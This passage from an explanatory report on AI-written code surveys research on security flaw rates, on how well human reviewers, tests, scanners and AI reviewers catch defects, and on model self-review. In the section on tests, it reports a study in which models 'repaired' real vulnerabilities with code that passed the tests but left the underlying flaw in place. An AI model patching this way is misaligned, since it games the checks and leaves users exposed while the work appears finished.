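Follow-up fixes in real projects also provide some indirect evidence on functional errors. Mao and colleagues found that, over 90 days, changes involving AI were slightly more likely than human ones to need a follow-up fix, and they took longer to settle. The study identified fixes by words such as "fix" in later commit messages, so the count includes security repairs and small corrections as well as fixes for functional errors.

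*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 files in public repositories that developers had attributed to AI. The analysis found at least one known type of weakness in 12.1% of the files. This rate is not directly comparable with the results of the designed tests, because a file is a different unit from a test task and people had presumably checked or edited some of the files. Even so, it shows that the 45% rate from those tests should not be assumed to hold for AI-written files in real projects.

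### How researchers decide which code is AI-written

Improta and colleagues knew which code was AI-written because they generated it themselves. Researchers studying real projects have to guess, since most AI-written code isn't labeled.

Mao and colleagues searched GitHub for comments that credited one of eleven AI tools, such as "by ChatGPT". They used a set of rules and a language model to remove irrelevant mentions, such as those in programs that only send questions to a chatbot, and worked out which function or file each remaining comment described. For the human-written group, they took code from the same projects that predated the first sign of AI. When they checked samples by hand, 85% to 88% of the files that the filters had accepted involved AI, and 87 of 100 functions matched what the comment described.

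Mislabeling code usually makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose AI-written code had 20 flaws per thousand lines and human-written code had 10. If 13% of the AI group were human-written, its measured rate would fall to 18.7. If developers had used AI without saying so for 20% of the human group, that group's rate would rise to 12. The measured gap would then be 6.7 instead of 10. Mislabeling could therefore explain some of the similarity that Mao and colleagues found.

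Relying on disclosure creates another bias, in an unknown direction. Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be unusually careful, or they may distrust the code and want to warn colleagues. Coding agents' automatic credit lines avoid some of this problem, but they don't cover code that a developer pasted in from a chat window.

Other researchers train programs to recognise AI-written code by its style, which does differ from people's, at least in older models. Improta and colleagues found that the models' code was more predictable than people's in all three languages, even after all the names in the code were replaced with neutral placeholders. But misclassified code can exaggerate the differences between AI and human work. A detector that links short, repetitive code with AI will tend to label a person's careless boilerplate as AI-written and a model's careful work as human. Detectors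 also tend to do worse on languages and models they were not trained on, and newer models' code is less distinctive. On the same tasks, code from Claude Opus 4.8, released by Anthropic in May 2026, was 79% to 99% as long as human code, depending on the language.

### Do newer models write safer code?

Newer models make far fewer functional errors, but their progress on security is smaller and less regular. The best evidence of progress on security is that OpenAI no longer leads Veracode's list alone. Vonk reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 73% of the tasks in October 2026, the same share as OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. In July, models that reason before answering did somewhat better than those that do not (56% to 51%).

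The top score has barely changed from the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. Newer models are also not always safer than the ones they replace. Surikov gave four Claude models 26 Python tasks covering nine types of flaw and ran each model on the full set 20 times. The scanners found no flaws in 46.9% of first drafts from Sonnet 4.6, but in only 34.8% of those from the later Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 did best, at 54.4%. With so few tasks, a small number of recurring mistakes could explain much of the difference between the two Sonnet models.

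Improta and colleagues compared code by Opus 4.8 with human code on 600 difficult tasks. The two had similar numbers of warnings for general defects, 933 for the model and 947 for people. The model still did worse on security, with warnings on 30.2% of tasks compared with 22.7% for people. The security gap was clear only in Python, where 7.5% of the model's functions and 1.5% of the human ones had a high-severity warning. The choice of tasks probably worked against the model, because the researchers picked tasks on which at least two older models had made the same type of mistake but did not require the human version to have any flaw. The gap may well be smaller on ordinary tasks.

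Veracode's scores measure the code that models write when the prompt doesn't mention security, but developers can ask for secure code. In research that Surikov cites, telling GPT models to act as security-minded developers cut the rate of flaws by up to 56%. Switching from the worst model to the best on Veracode's October test would have cut the rate by about as much, from 56% of tasks to 27%.

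## Does human review catch the errors and security flaws?

Human review catches some of the flaws in AI-written code, but people miss many of those that cause no visible failure. In the most direct experiment so far, developers working with a coding agent fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, and when they missed one, they were usually confident that the code was right. That experiment tested how well developers check the code they produce with an agent. Few studies seem to have directly measured what a second person catches in an agent's work, so the evidence on code review is mostly indirect or older than the tools.

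The catch rate is the percentage of flaws in a code change that a check finds. To calculate it, researchers need to know the total number of flaws, so they usually have to plant them, because records of real reviews include only the flaws that reviewers found.

### What reviewers caught before AI

In two open-source projects, only about a quarter of the changes developers made during code review affected what the program does. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) classified more than 1,400 of these changes in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* and found that the rest, roughly 75%, concerned maintainability, such as code comments and names. Bacchelli and Bird had counted review comments instead. Changes are a better measure of what review achieves, because developers discarded 7% to 35% of the review comments and made 10% to 22% of the changes without any written comment.

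Neither count shows what share of the errors reviewers caught. If reviewers prompted 350 functional changes, the code may have contained 400 functional errors or 4,000. The two projects were also unusually disciplined. Beller and colleagues looked at more than 30 projects that claimed to review every change, and only these two did.

Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security flaws, some of which the researchers had planted. None found every known flaw, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better at finding them. An ordinary reviewer, who has other work to do and isn't paid specifically to find security flaws, would probably do worse.

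Most reviewers don't look specifically for security flaws. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers, most of whom worked on security-sensitive software, what they focus on during code review. Only nine mentioned security. After the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always considered it. Some of them may well consider it without thinking to mention it, but the size of the gap suggests that many don't.

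Reviewers find more security flaws when they are told to look for them. In one online experiment, developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, a mistake related to the SQL injection in the password-reset form. Many of those who missed the flaw found it after being warned that it was there. In a follow-up experiment, asking developers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a flaw, but adding a security checklist did not significantly improve their chances further.

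In the first experiment, however, 60 of the 146 participants could not find the flaw even when they knew the code contained one. They presumably lacked the necessary knowledge, which a reminder cannot supply. A company that tells its reviewers to "think about security" can therefore expect them to catch more flaws but still miss many.

Some evidence from finished software also suggests that review is worthwhile. In open-source projects, the parts of a program where people had reviewed more of the changes tended to need fewer fixes after release. This is a correlation, and careful teams may both review more and write better code, so it is weak evidence of how many flaws review itself removed.

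### Two early experiments that seem to disagree

Two experiments tested whether people produced less secure code with an AI coding assistant. Both date from the period of OpenAI's Codex, the model family behind the original Copilot.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related tasks in several programming languages, such as encrypting text and storing a user's input in a database. Participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code overall than those without, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer security flaws.

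In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) had 58 student programmers program a shopping list in C, a language in which the programmer manages the computer's memory directly. Students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most about 10% higher than students without one. The researchers concluded that the assistant added little risk in this setting. The study found a small effect or none, not an improvement, although people often cite it as the opposite of the earlier study.

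The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A developer who does not know which encryption methods are safe cannot tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and without an assistant they might have had to read the documentation. Students working alone often make memory errors in C, so an assistant that makes them too does not stand out. The tools also differed. Participants in the first experiment typed requests and received whole answers, while the students in the second saw suggestions as they wrote, which leaves more of the structure for the programmer to decide. Each study had about 50 people, so chance could also account for part of the gap.

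Both experiments compared finished code written with and without AI. Neither measured what share of the assistant's flaws people noticed, because a participant who received a safe suggestion would count the same as one who repaired an unsafe one. Both experiments are also outdated, because the models were far weaker than today's and neither assistant could run tests or correct its own work.

In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) describe the human studies on this subject as mixed but concerning. In their pilot for a planned larger experiment, eight PhD students tried to repair security flaws in Python programs, sometimes with a chat assistant and sometimes without. The researchers ran hidden security tests on each patch to find "fake fixes", which pass the tests the developer can see but leave the flaw in place. The students submitted two fake fixes without the assistant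 and none with it, although the researchers had expected more with it. The students made 16 attempts each way, producing eight secure patches with the assistant and seven without.

A difference of one patch proves nothing, and the pilot used a small, dated model, GPT-4o mini. Biolo and colleagues have kept their hypothesis for the main study, for which they plan to recruit 60 freelance developers. But the 2022 result may no longer hold.

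### 28 of 71 hidden defects

The best measurement of the author check with a coding agent comes from Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each by instructing an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made the automated checks fail with a message pointing to the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed every check. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

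Participants readily dealt with the defects that made the checks fail. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects, a total based on two recordings per person minus one recording that failed. They noticed another four but did not manage to repair them. Counting those as catches raises the rate to about 45%.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the required checks, but this was often not enough. In one task, for example, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent in general terms to check its work would not.

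The 43 failures break down as follows:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but did not see what it meant | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but failed to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never had evidence of the defect. A developer who only reran the supplied example could still have told Sonar they always check their code.

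Participants' confidence was also not a reliable sign that they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they had missed the defect as when they had fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Most people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed.

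Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect after they found it, so the difference does not by itself mean that people should take twice as long.

Skill in Python mattered more than experience with AI. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. The groups are small, and the advanced programmers faced only 14 silent defects between them, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that finding a defect depends on understanding the code.

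Participants also fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. They did not check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap. Developers at work rarely learn so quickly what they missed, and a security flaw may stay hidden for years.

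The 39% catch rate may not apply to developers in general. Rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so a different choice of tasks could have produced a very different average. The tasks were short and artificial, the stakes were low, and one participant said they would have tried harder on serious work. On the other hand, the functions were small enough to read in full, which agents' real pull requests often are not. The defects were functional errors, and security flaws may be harder to catch because the requirements seldom mention them.

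Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar mixture of weak judgement and confidence. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should always be true at that point in a program, for example that a reset link's expiry time is in the future. Developers use assertions to catch errors, and models can now write them. The researchers asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether model-written assertions were correct. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain English explanations did not help overall.

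If these judgements are treated as simple approvals and rejections, approval at those rates is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. Suppose a model writes 100 assertions, 80 of them correct. The programmers would approve about 59 of the correct ones and reject the other 21, but they would also approve 10 of the 20 incorrect ones. About 15% of the approved assertions would then be wrong, compared with 20% before review.

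### Does the label "AI-generated" make reviewers more careful?

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers read code differently if they think AI wrote it. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience, each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

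People wrote all the code in the study before Copilot or ChatGPT was widely available. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI, giving the date and the prompt supposedly used. Other participants saw the same passages without the labels, so any difference in how people read them had to come from the label.

Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer. The difference was negligible for simple passages but grew with complexity. They looked for about five seconds longer at a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds longer, or 60%, at one complex 25-line function. The distance their eyes jumped between points did not change. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

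This may understate the benefit of the extra time. Khojah and colleagues mention earlier eye-tracking research in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs. The length of eye movements is also an indirect measure of thoroughness, since a reviewer may make jumps of similar size whether they read a line once or three times.

The label identified the code as AI-written and also included the prompt. Fourteen reviewers said they had used the prompt to understand the code or to check whether it did what the prompt asked. Some of the extra time may therefore reflect a useful comparison that reviewers would also have made with a human author's description, rather than suspicion of AI.

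The experiment cannot show whether reviewers caught more faults. The researchers planted faults in the files, but they told participants that their performance would not be assessed and did not count how many faults each person found. The same faults appeared with and without the label, so a count would have shown whether believing that AI wrote the code changes the share of faults reviewers catch.

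Of the 32 reviewers, 20 said they applied the same criteria to all the code and 12 said they did not. Reviewers who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic but untidy code, so they concentrated on readability, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. A reviewer who trusted AI more could therefore spend longer on AI-written code and still be less likely to notice a logic error, such as ignoring refunds.

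Surveys suggest that reviewers intend to be more careful with AI's work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones and were more likely to withhold approval if doubts remained. But they described much the same range of checks for both. Like the participants in the eye-tracking study, they reported more caution without a clearly different method.

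### What records of real projects leave out

Studies of agents' pull requests are much larger than these experiments, but they do not measure what share of flaws reviewers catch. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) examines security-related pull requests by agents, and uses the time until review and the final decision as signs of how closely people reviewed them. Both are reasonable signs, but a reviewer may be slow because of a holiday, or reject a change because a colleague has already made it.

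*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares the attention that five agents' work receives. Copilot's pull requests averaged 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes, while Codex's and Devin's typically had one or two quick reviews. This could mean that Copilot's reviewers were stricter, that its code needed more correction, or that Copilot, as GitHub's own agent, leaves fuller records on GitHub. The researchers had review records for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's.

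In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) come closest to describing what happens when review fails. They examined commits from the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories between 2022 and 2025, and more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly catalogued security flaws. According to their abstract, when review is shallow, defects introduced by AI last longer, remain exposed to attack over the network and spread to more files and projects.

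That account is plausible, but the results do not support it, because Wang and colleagues report no measure of review depth and no figures for how long defects lasted. They report that flaws in code they classed as AI-written were about as severe as those in human code, and somewhat more often open to attack over a network (86.8% against 80.8%).

Even those comparisons depend on an inaccurate program for detecting AI-written code. In a test on equal amounts of AI and human code, it recognised 72% of the AI-written files, but its overall accuracy implies that it also labelled about 29% of the human files as AI. Wang and colleagues used it to class 25.4% of Java files and 27.3% of C files in the real projects as AI-written. If it mislabelled human files at the same rate there, it would have produced similar figures even if people had written every file. The paper also contradicts itself on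 whether AI introduced more flaws than it fixed. These problems make it unreliable as evidence that shallow review lets AI's defects persist.

A better field study would follow individual changes from review to later failure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* recommends this, along with controlled studies of how AI-authored pull requests affect reviewers' judgement and fatigue. *Plausible Is Not Enough* similarly calls for experiments on approval decisions. Both papers appeared in October 2026, five years after Copilot's launch. By then, many companies relied on human review as their main safeguard.

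### Automation bias and other reasons people miss flaws

People most often attribute missed flaws to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers studied this bias in other automated systems long before language models. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the wider concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when the machine fails.

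A related problem is complacency, in which people monitor a system less as it proves reliable. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described checking the system's work at first and then leaving it alone once it was "doing a good job". *Habituation at the Gate* found that experienced reviewers of agents' pull requests approve more of them and comment less, which complacency would also explain.

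Checking less as a tool improves can be reasonable. Suppose a full check takes 20 minutes and the reviewer catches every flaw. If one change in five has a flaw, the reviewer spends 100 minutes for each flaw found. If one in 50 has a flaw, that rises to almost 17 hours. This wouldn't be worth the time for changes to an internal prototype, but it may be for changes to the login system. The bias is failing to distinguish between such cases, or checking so lightly that the result is bound to look fine.

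The experiments do not yet show that automation bias is the main cause. Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that checked a human colleague's code, so their participants might have missed just as many defects there. Khojah and colleagues found that people spent more time on code when they believed AI had written it, whereas a simple form of the bias would lead them to spend less. Older security experiments also show that people missed many flaws before AI.

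Passing tests may be a more specific reason that reviewers miss defects. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that they found agents' code hard to review and had begun to treat test results as a guarantee of correctness. In earlier eye-tracking research that Khojah and colleagues cite, reviewers who thought a program had written a patch shifted their attention from the code to the tests. Tests are good evidence about the cases they cover, but if the agent also wrote the tests, a requirement it misunderstood may be missing from both them and the code. One participant in the hidden-defects experiment saw both checks pass and assumed the solution was correct. Another noticed that the supplied example didn't mix capital and small letters, tested a mixture, and found the defect.

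Working with an assistant can also take up some of the attention that checking needs. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased developers' workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper's explanation is that developers still have to understand the code themselves, but also have to manage the assistant and compare its answers with their own understanding. The extra effort does not by itself show that they missed more flaws.

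AI tools can direct developers' attention as well as take it up. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received an AI-written review found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. They looked where the AI's comments pointed. Students who accept suggestions quickly seem to read them less. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a completion tool that occasionally tested whether students were paying attention. Those who accepted more suggestions did worse on these tests, and those who paused longer over suggestions did better. This is a correlation, and weaker students may simply accept more suggestions.

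Work pressure is a more obvious candidate, but there is little experimental evidence on it. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review patches labelled high or low priority. The label changed how long the students took and how hard they looked, but not which patches they accepted. They also rated high-priority patches as better, even though the researchers had controlled for quality. A label in a laboratory is mild pressure compared with a queue of 40 pull requests. Practitioners whose views Agarwal and colleagues collected describe a longer-term effect, in which volume makes reviews shallow and shallow reviews erode the skill that later reviews depend on. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they closely resemble Bainbridge's argument.

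Finally, the developer who submits code and the person who reviews it can each leave the checking to the other. Participants in the study by Khojah and colleagues disagreed on which of the two should verify AI-written code. If the developer expects the reviewer to find any mistakes, and the reviewer assumes the developer has read the code, a change can pass review without either of them examining it.

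These causes call for different remedies. A reminder about security helps a reviewer who was not thinking about it, but not one who would not recognise the flaw. More time helps an overloaded reviewer, but not if they spend it rerunning the same example. The results of the hidden-defects experiment favour the narrower habit of asking what the existing tests leave out and testing that.

### How much better would review have to get?

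More flaws get through review when a team merges more changes, even if AI-written code has no more flaws per change than human code and reviewers catch the same share of them. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month with an average of 0.2 flaws each, and reviewers catch half of the flaws. Of the 20 flaws, 10 get through. If the team doubles its output, there are 40 flaws and 20 get through. To keep that number at 10, reviewers would have to catch 30 of the 40, or 75%.

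The number of flaws that get through review is the number of changes, times the average number of flaws per change, times the share of flaws that reviewers miss. If the number of changes doubles and the flaws per change stay the same, the share missed has to halve to keep the total from rising. The table uses the same invented starting figures throughout.

| Changes | Flaws per change | Flaws present | Catch rate | Flaws that get through |
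|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 75% | 10 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 87.5% | 10 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 50% | 10 |

The last row shows that if better models or prompts halve the flaws in each change, the team can double its output without improving review. Halving may be realistic for functional errors, where models have improved greatly, but it is less realistic for security flaws, where progress has been slower.

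The total number of flaws matters more for security than for minor bugs. A team that ships twice as many features might reasonably accept twice as many minor bugs, since the rate per feature is the same. But an attacker needs only one way in, and customers whose accounts are stolen are not helped by the other features being safe.

The calculation also treats review as a single check, but on most teams the author checks the code too. If the author catches 40% of the flaws and a reviewer catches half of the rest, 30% get through, or 12 of the 40 flaws in the example. If only the reviewer checks, 50% get through, or 20 flaws. These figures assume that the reviewer is as good at finding the flaws the author missed as at finding the others. The missed flaws are likely to be harder to find, and if both people rely on the same passing tests, the second check may add very little.

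Reviewers also don't see every change. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed about 89 of every 100 pull requests at first, and 211 of every 310 later. With the same invented rates, about 11 flaws would get through from the first 100 and about 41 from the later 310. Even if reviewers caught every flaw in the changes they read, about 20 would remain in the 99 that no person reviewed. Those unreviewed changes were probably simpler, so they may have contained fewer flaws.

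## Can AI reviewers and automated checks do the reviewer's job?

Automated checks can do much of the work of finding defects, but they cannot tell whether a change serves its purpose unless someone specifies that purpose. AI reviewers come closest to replacing a human reviewer because they can read both the request and the code. But in a November 2026 benchmark, the best AI reviewer found only about a third of the known defects.

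### A correct solution to the wrong problem

Suppose someone is flooding the online shop's customers with password-reset emails. The product manager writes "limit reset requests to five an hour", meaning five for each customer, and a developer passes this on to a coding agent. The agent writes code that counts requests by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and refuses the sixth in any hour. The code does this correctly, but the attacker can switch connections and still send one customer hundreds of emails, while people in an office that shares a connection may be refused after five requests between them.

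| Check | What it compares the code with | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tests | The agent's reading of the request | Pass |
| Security scanner | Known dangerous patterns | Pass |
| Formal proof that no connection exceeds five requests an hour | The property someone chose to prove | Pass |
| AI reviewer with the code and its description | The description and general knowledge | Probably a pass |
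| AI reviewer that also has the customers' complaints | The original problem | Good chance of an objection |
| Colleague who knows about the complaints | The original problem | Good chance of an objection |

The outcome depends more on what the reviewer knows than on whether the reviewer is human. A colleague who has never heard of the complaints could easily approve this change. A capable AI reviewer might question it even without knowing about the complaints, because limits based on IP addresses are well known to be weak, but someone would still have to explain what the product manager meant.

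### Tests, fuzzers and scanners

Every automated check needs some standard for what counts as wrong. A test's standard is the answer its author expects, which will be wrong if the author misunderstood the request. Tests are still valuable, partly because a team can rerun them after every later change.

Passing tests are weaker evidence that a security flaw is gone. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to repair six serious flaws in real software. The models often added code that satisfied the tests without removing the underlying cause, or blocked only some of the ways to exploit the flaw. The researchers, who work at the password-manager company 1Password, chose complex flaws and varied the accuracy of the models' instructions, so routine repairs may well go better.

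A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. It doesn't need an expected output for each input, because a crash is almost always a mistake. A fuzzer would miss the faulty reset limit because it never causes a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses "logic bugs" to mean cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

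AI and fuzzers also find different security flaws. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) describes Google's comparison of two of its own tools on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Over six months, the AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. In separate experiments the overlap was closer to 60%, but each method still found many flaws that the other could not, and Groß recommends using both.

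Scanners can also be combined with AI. Surikov had one model review AI-written Python code and another repair it, which reduced scanner warnings by 42%. When the repairing model also received the scanners' results, warnings fell by 57%. The second figure is somewhat inflated because Surikov used the same scanners to evaluate the repairs. Depending on the model and set-up, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a type of warning that the original code did not have, so a team that lets AI fix flaws in its code needs to scan the code again afterwards.

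### How AI reviewers work

An AI reviewer first reads the diff and its description. It may also gather context, such as the function that sends the reset email, other limits in the shop's code and the request that led to the change. Some AI reviewers can also run code. A useful test of the reset limit would be to request a hundred emails for one customer from a hundred connections. Finally, the reviewer comments on particular lines, often with replacement code that the author can apply.

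The simplest tools read only the diff and then write comments. They can spot a reversed comparison but not a conflict with a file outside the diff. Other tools have the model criticise and revise its draft review before anyone sees it.

### How many defects they find

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested nine AI reviewers on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects. Each pull request had introduced a defect that someone later reported and fixed. The researchers, who work at the cloud software company Nutanix, built eight of the reviewers for the study. The ninth, Google's Gemini Code Assist, was the only commercial review product. The best two reviewers, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about 33% of the defects, and Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

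These percentages are not comparable with the catch rates of human reviewers, because the projects had already merged all of these defects and any human reviewers had missed them. Finding a third of them is therefore fairly encouraging for AI as an extra check. In the earlier invented example, people missed 20 of 40 flaws, and an AI reviewer that found a third of those 20 would leave about 13. But the benchmark doesn't include the flaws that people catch, so it can't show what would happen if AI replaced the human reviewer.

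The test was easier than real review in an important way, because a model first removed defects that a reviewer could not infer from the code. This filter would probably have excluded the mistaken reset limit. The models may also have seen some of the later fixes in their training data, since the projects are public. But the reviewers that Pereira and colleagues built did not run any code and used models older than the best ones available in late 2026, so today's tools may do considerably better.

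The two best reviewers found 46% and 49% of high-severity defects but only 26% to 27% of medium-severity ones. Having a model criticise its own review raised the detection rate for all four models tested, though the increase was not always statistically significant.

Real reviews often take several rounds, which adds another difficulty. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on changes that developers had revised in response to comments. It found that existing review tools missed many defects when the evidence was spread across the discussion and successive versions of the code.

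*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers also frequently judged correct code as failing to meet its requirements. Dismissing these false alarms takes a person's time, and if the code's author passes every comment to a coding agent, the agent may change working code in response to a mistaken one.

### CriticGPT and the case for working together

An early experiment suggested that people and AI could offset each other's weaknesses. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. To train it, contractors inserted bugs into code and wrote comments as if they had found them. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, human judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's in 63% of cases. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented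 some. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer.

This was OpenAI's evaluation of its own model, which is now obsolete. In the later controlled study of expert developers, mentioned in the previous section, however, AI-written reviews did not increase the number of serious problems the developers found. The benefit of combining human and AI review probably depends on whether the person examines the code independently or only checks the AI's comments. Someone who only checks the comments can remove false alarms but will not find what the AI missed.

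### Which comments developers act on

Developers mark most AI review comments as resolved in some projects, but this is weak evidence of how many defects the tools catch. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments in 341 Python repositories on GitHub. Project members had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for the coding tool Cursor and 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex.

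Marking a comment as resolved only closes the discussion, and the code may not have changed. Also, only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with 88% for Cursor and 89% for Codex. Many of Copilot's other comments suggested better documentation or an alternative approach, which may be easier to accept than a claim that the code is wrong. A tool's comments can be rated useful even when it misses most defects. AI judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful in the test where it found 8.1% of the known defects.

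Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the suggestion. In 112, the developer said the code was deliberate, and in 67, the developer said the AI's suggestion was incorrect. Only a small share of unresolved comments had any reply, so these reasons may not apply to the rest.

Other studies have found that developers act on fewer AI comments. Cynthia and colleagues cite research in which 60% to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined more than 22,000 comments from 16 tools and found that the tools varied widely in how often their comments led to changes. Developers were more likely to act on comments that were short, included code, or came from a review someone had requested. Requested reviews may have led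 to more changes because developers asked for them when they were ready to use them.

Fatima and Bangash (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, analysed 7,416 reviewer bots' comments on agents' work and found them generally clear and concise but only moderately relevant to the code. An AI reviewer may save little time if a person has to read many such comments to find a few that matter. That would fit Newman and colleagues' finding that reviewers who used AI had no less trouble keeping up.

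### Can a model review its own work?

Among LeadDev's respondents, 47% said their organisations had coding agents review their own code. The usual objection is that a model will repeat its own mistakes. A model that wrote the reset limit to count by IP address will probably approve that choice when it reviews the code. The conversation in which it wrote the code may also bias the review, because it contains the reasons for the original choice.

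One common reply is that a team can start a new session, so that the reviewing model doesn't see the earlier conversation. Another is that it can use a different model, which may have learned different habits. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argued for a new session, comparing it to review by a colleague who did not write the code, and reported that reviewing in a new session found more errors.

A later paper by the same researcher, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), weakened that result. It reanalysed the data without a batch of records of uncertain origin. On a score that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, a new session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that was not significant. The reviewer in the new session also did not see the original request, so it could judge the work more independently but could not check whether the work met the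 request.

The evidence for using a different model is better, though still limited. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by one of Anthropic's Claude models. Two reviews by the same Claude model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer. A weaker outside model offered no advantage over having Claude review its own work.

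Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. On code, Claude scored better than the other models at reviewing its own work, so it is unclear how much pairing different models would help an ordinary software team.

Different models miss partly different errors. When Song compared two sessions of the same model, both found 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. For sessions of different models, the overlap was 37% to 46%. But models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Song cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so switching models may help less as models improve.

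The objection to self-review is therefore partly right. A model can find some of its own errors, and a second strong model will probably find more, but neither approach reliably makes up for a vague request. Two models given "five an hour" without the customers' complaints could easily misinterpret it in the same way, as could two people.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries show

A formal proof can show that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, while a test covers only the inputs someone tries. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

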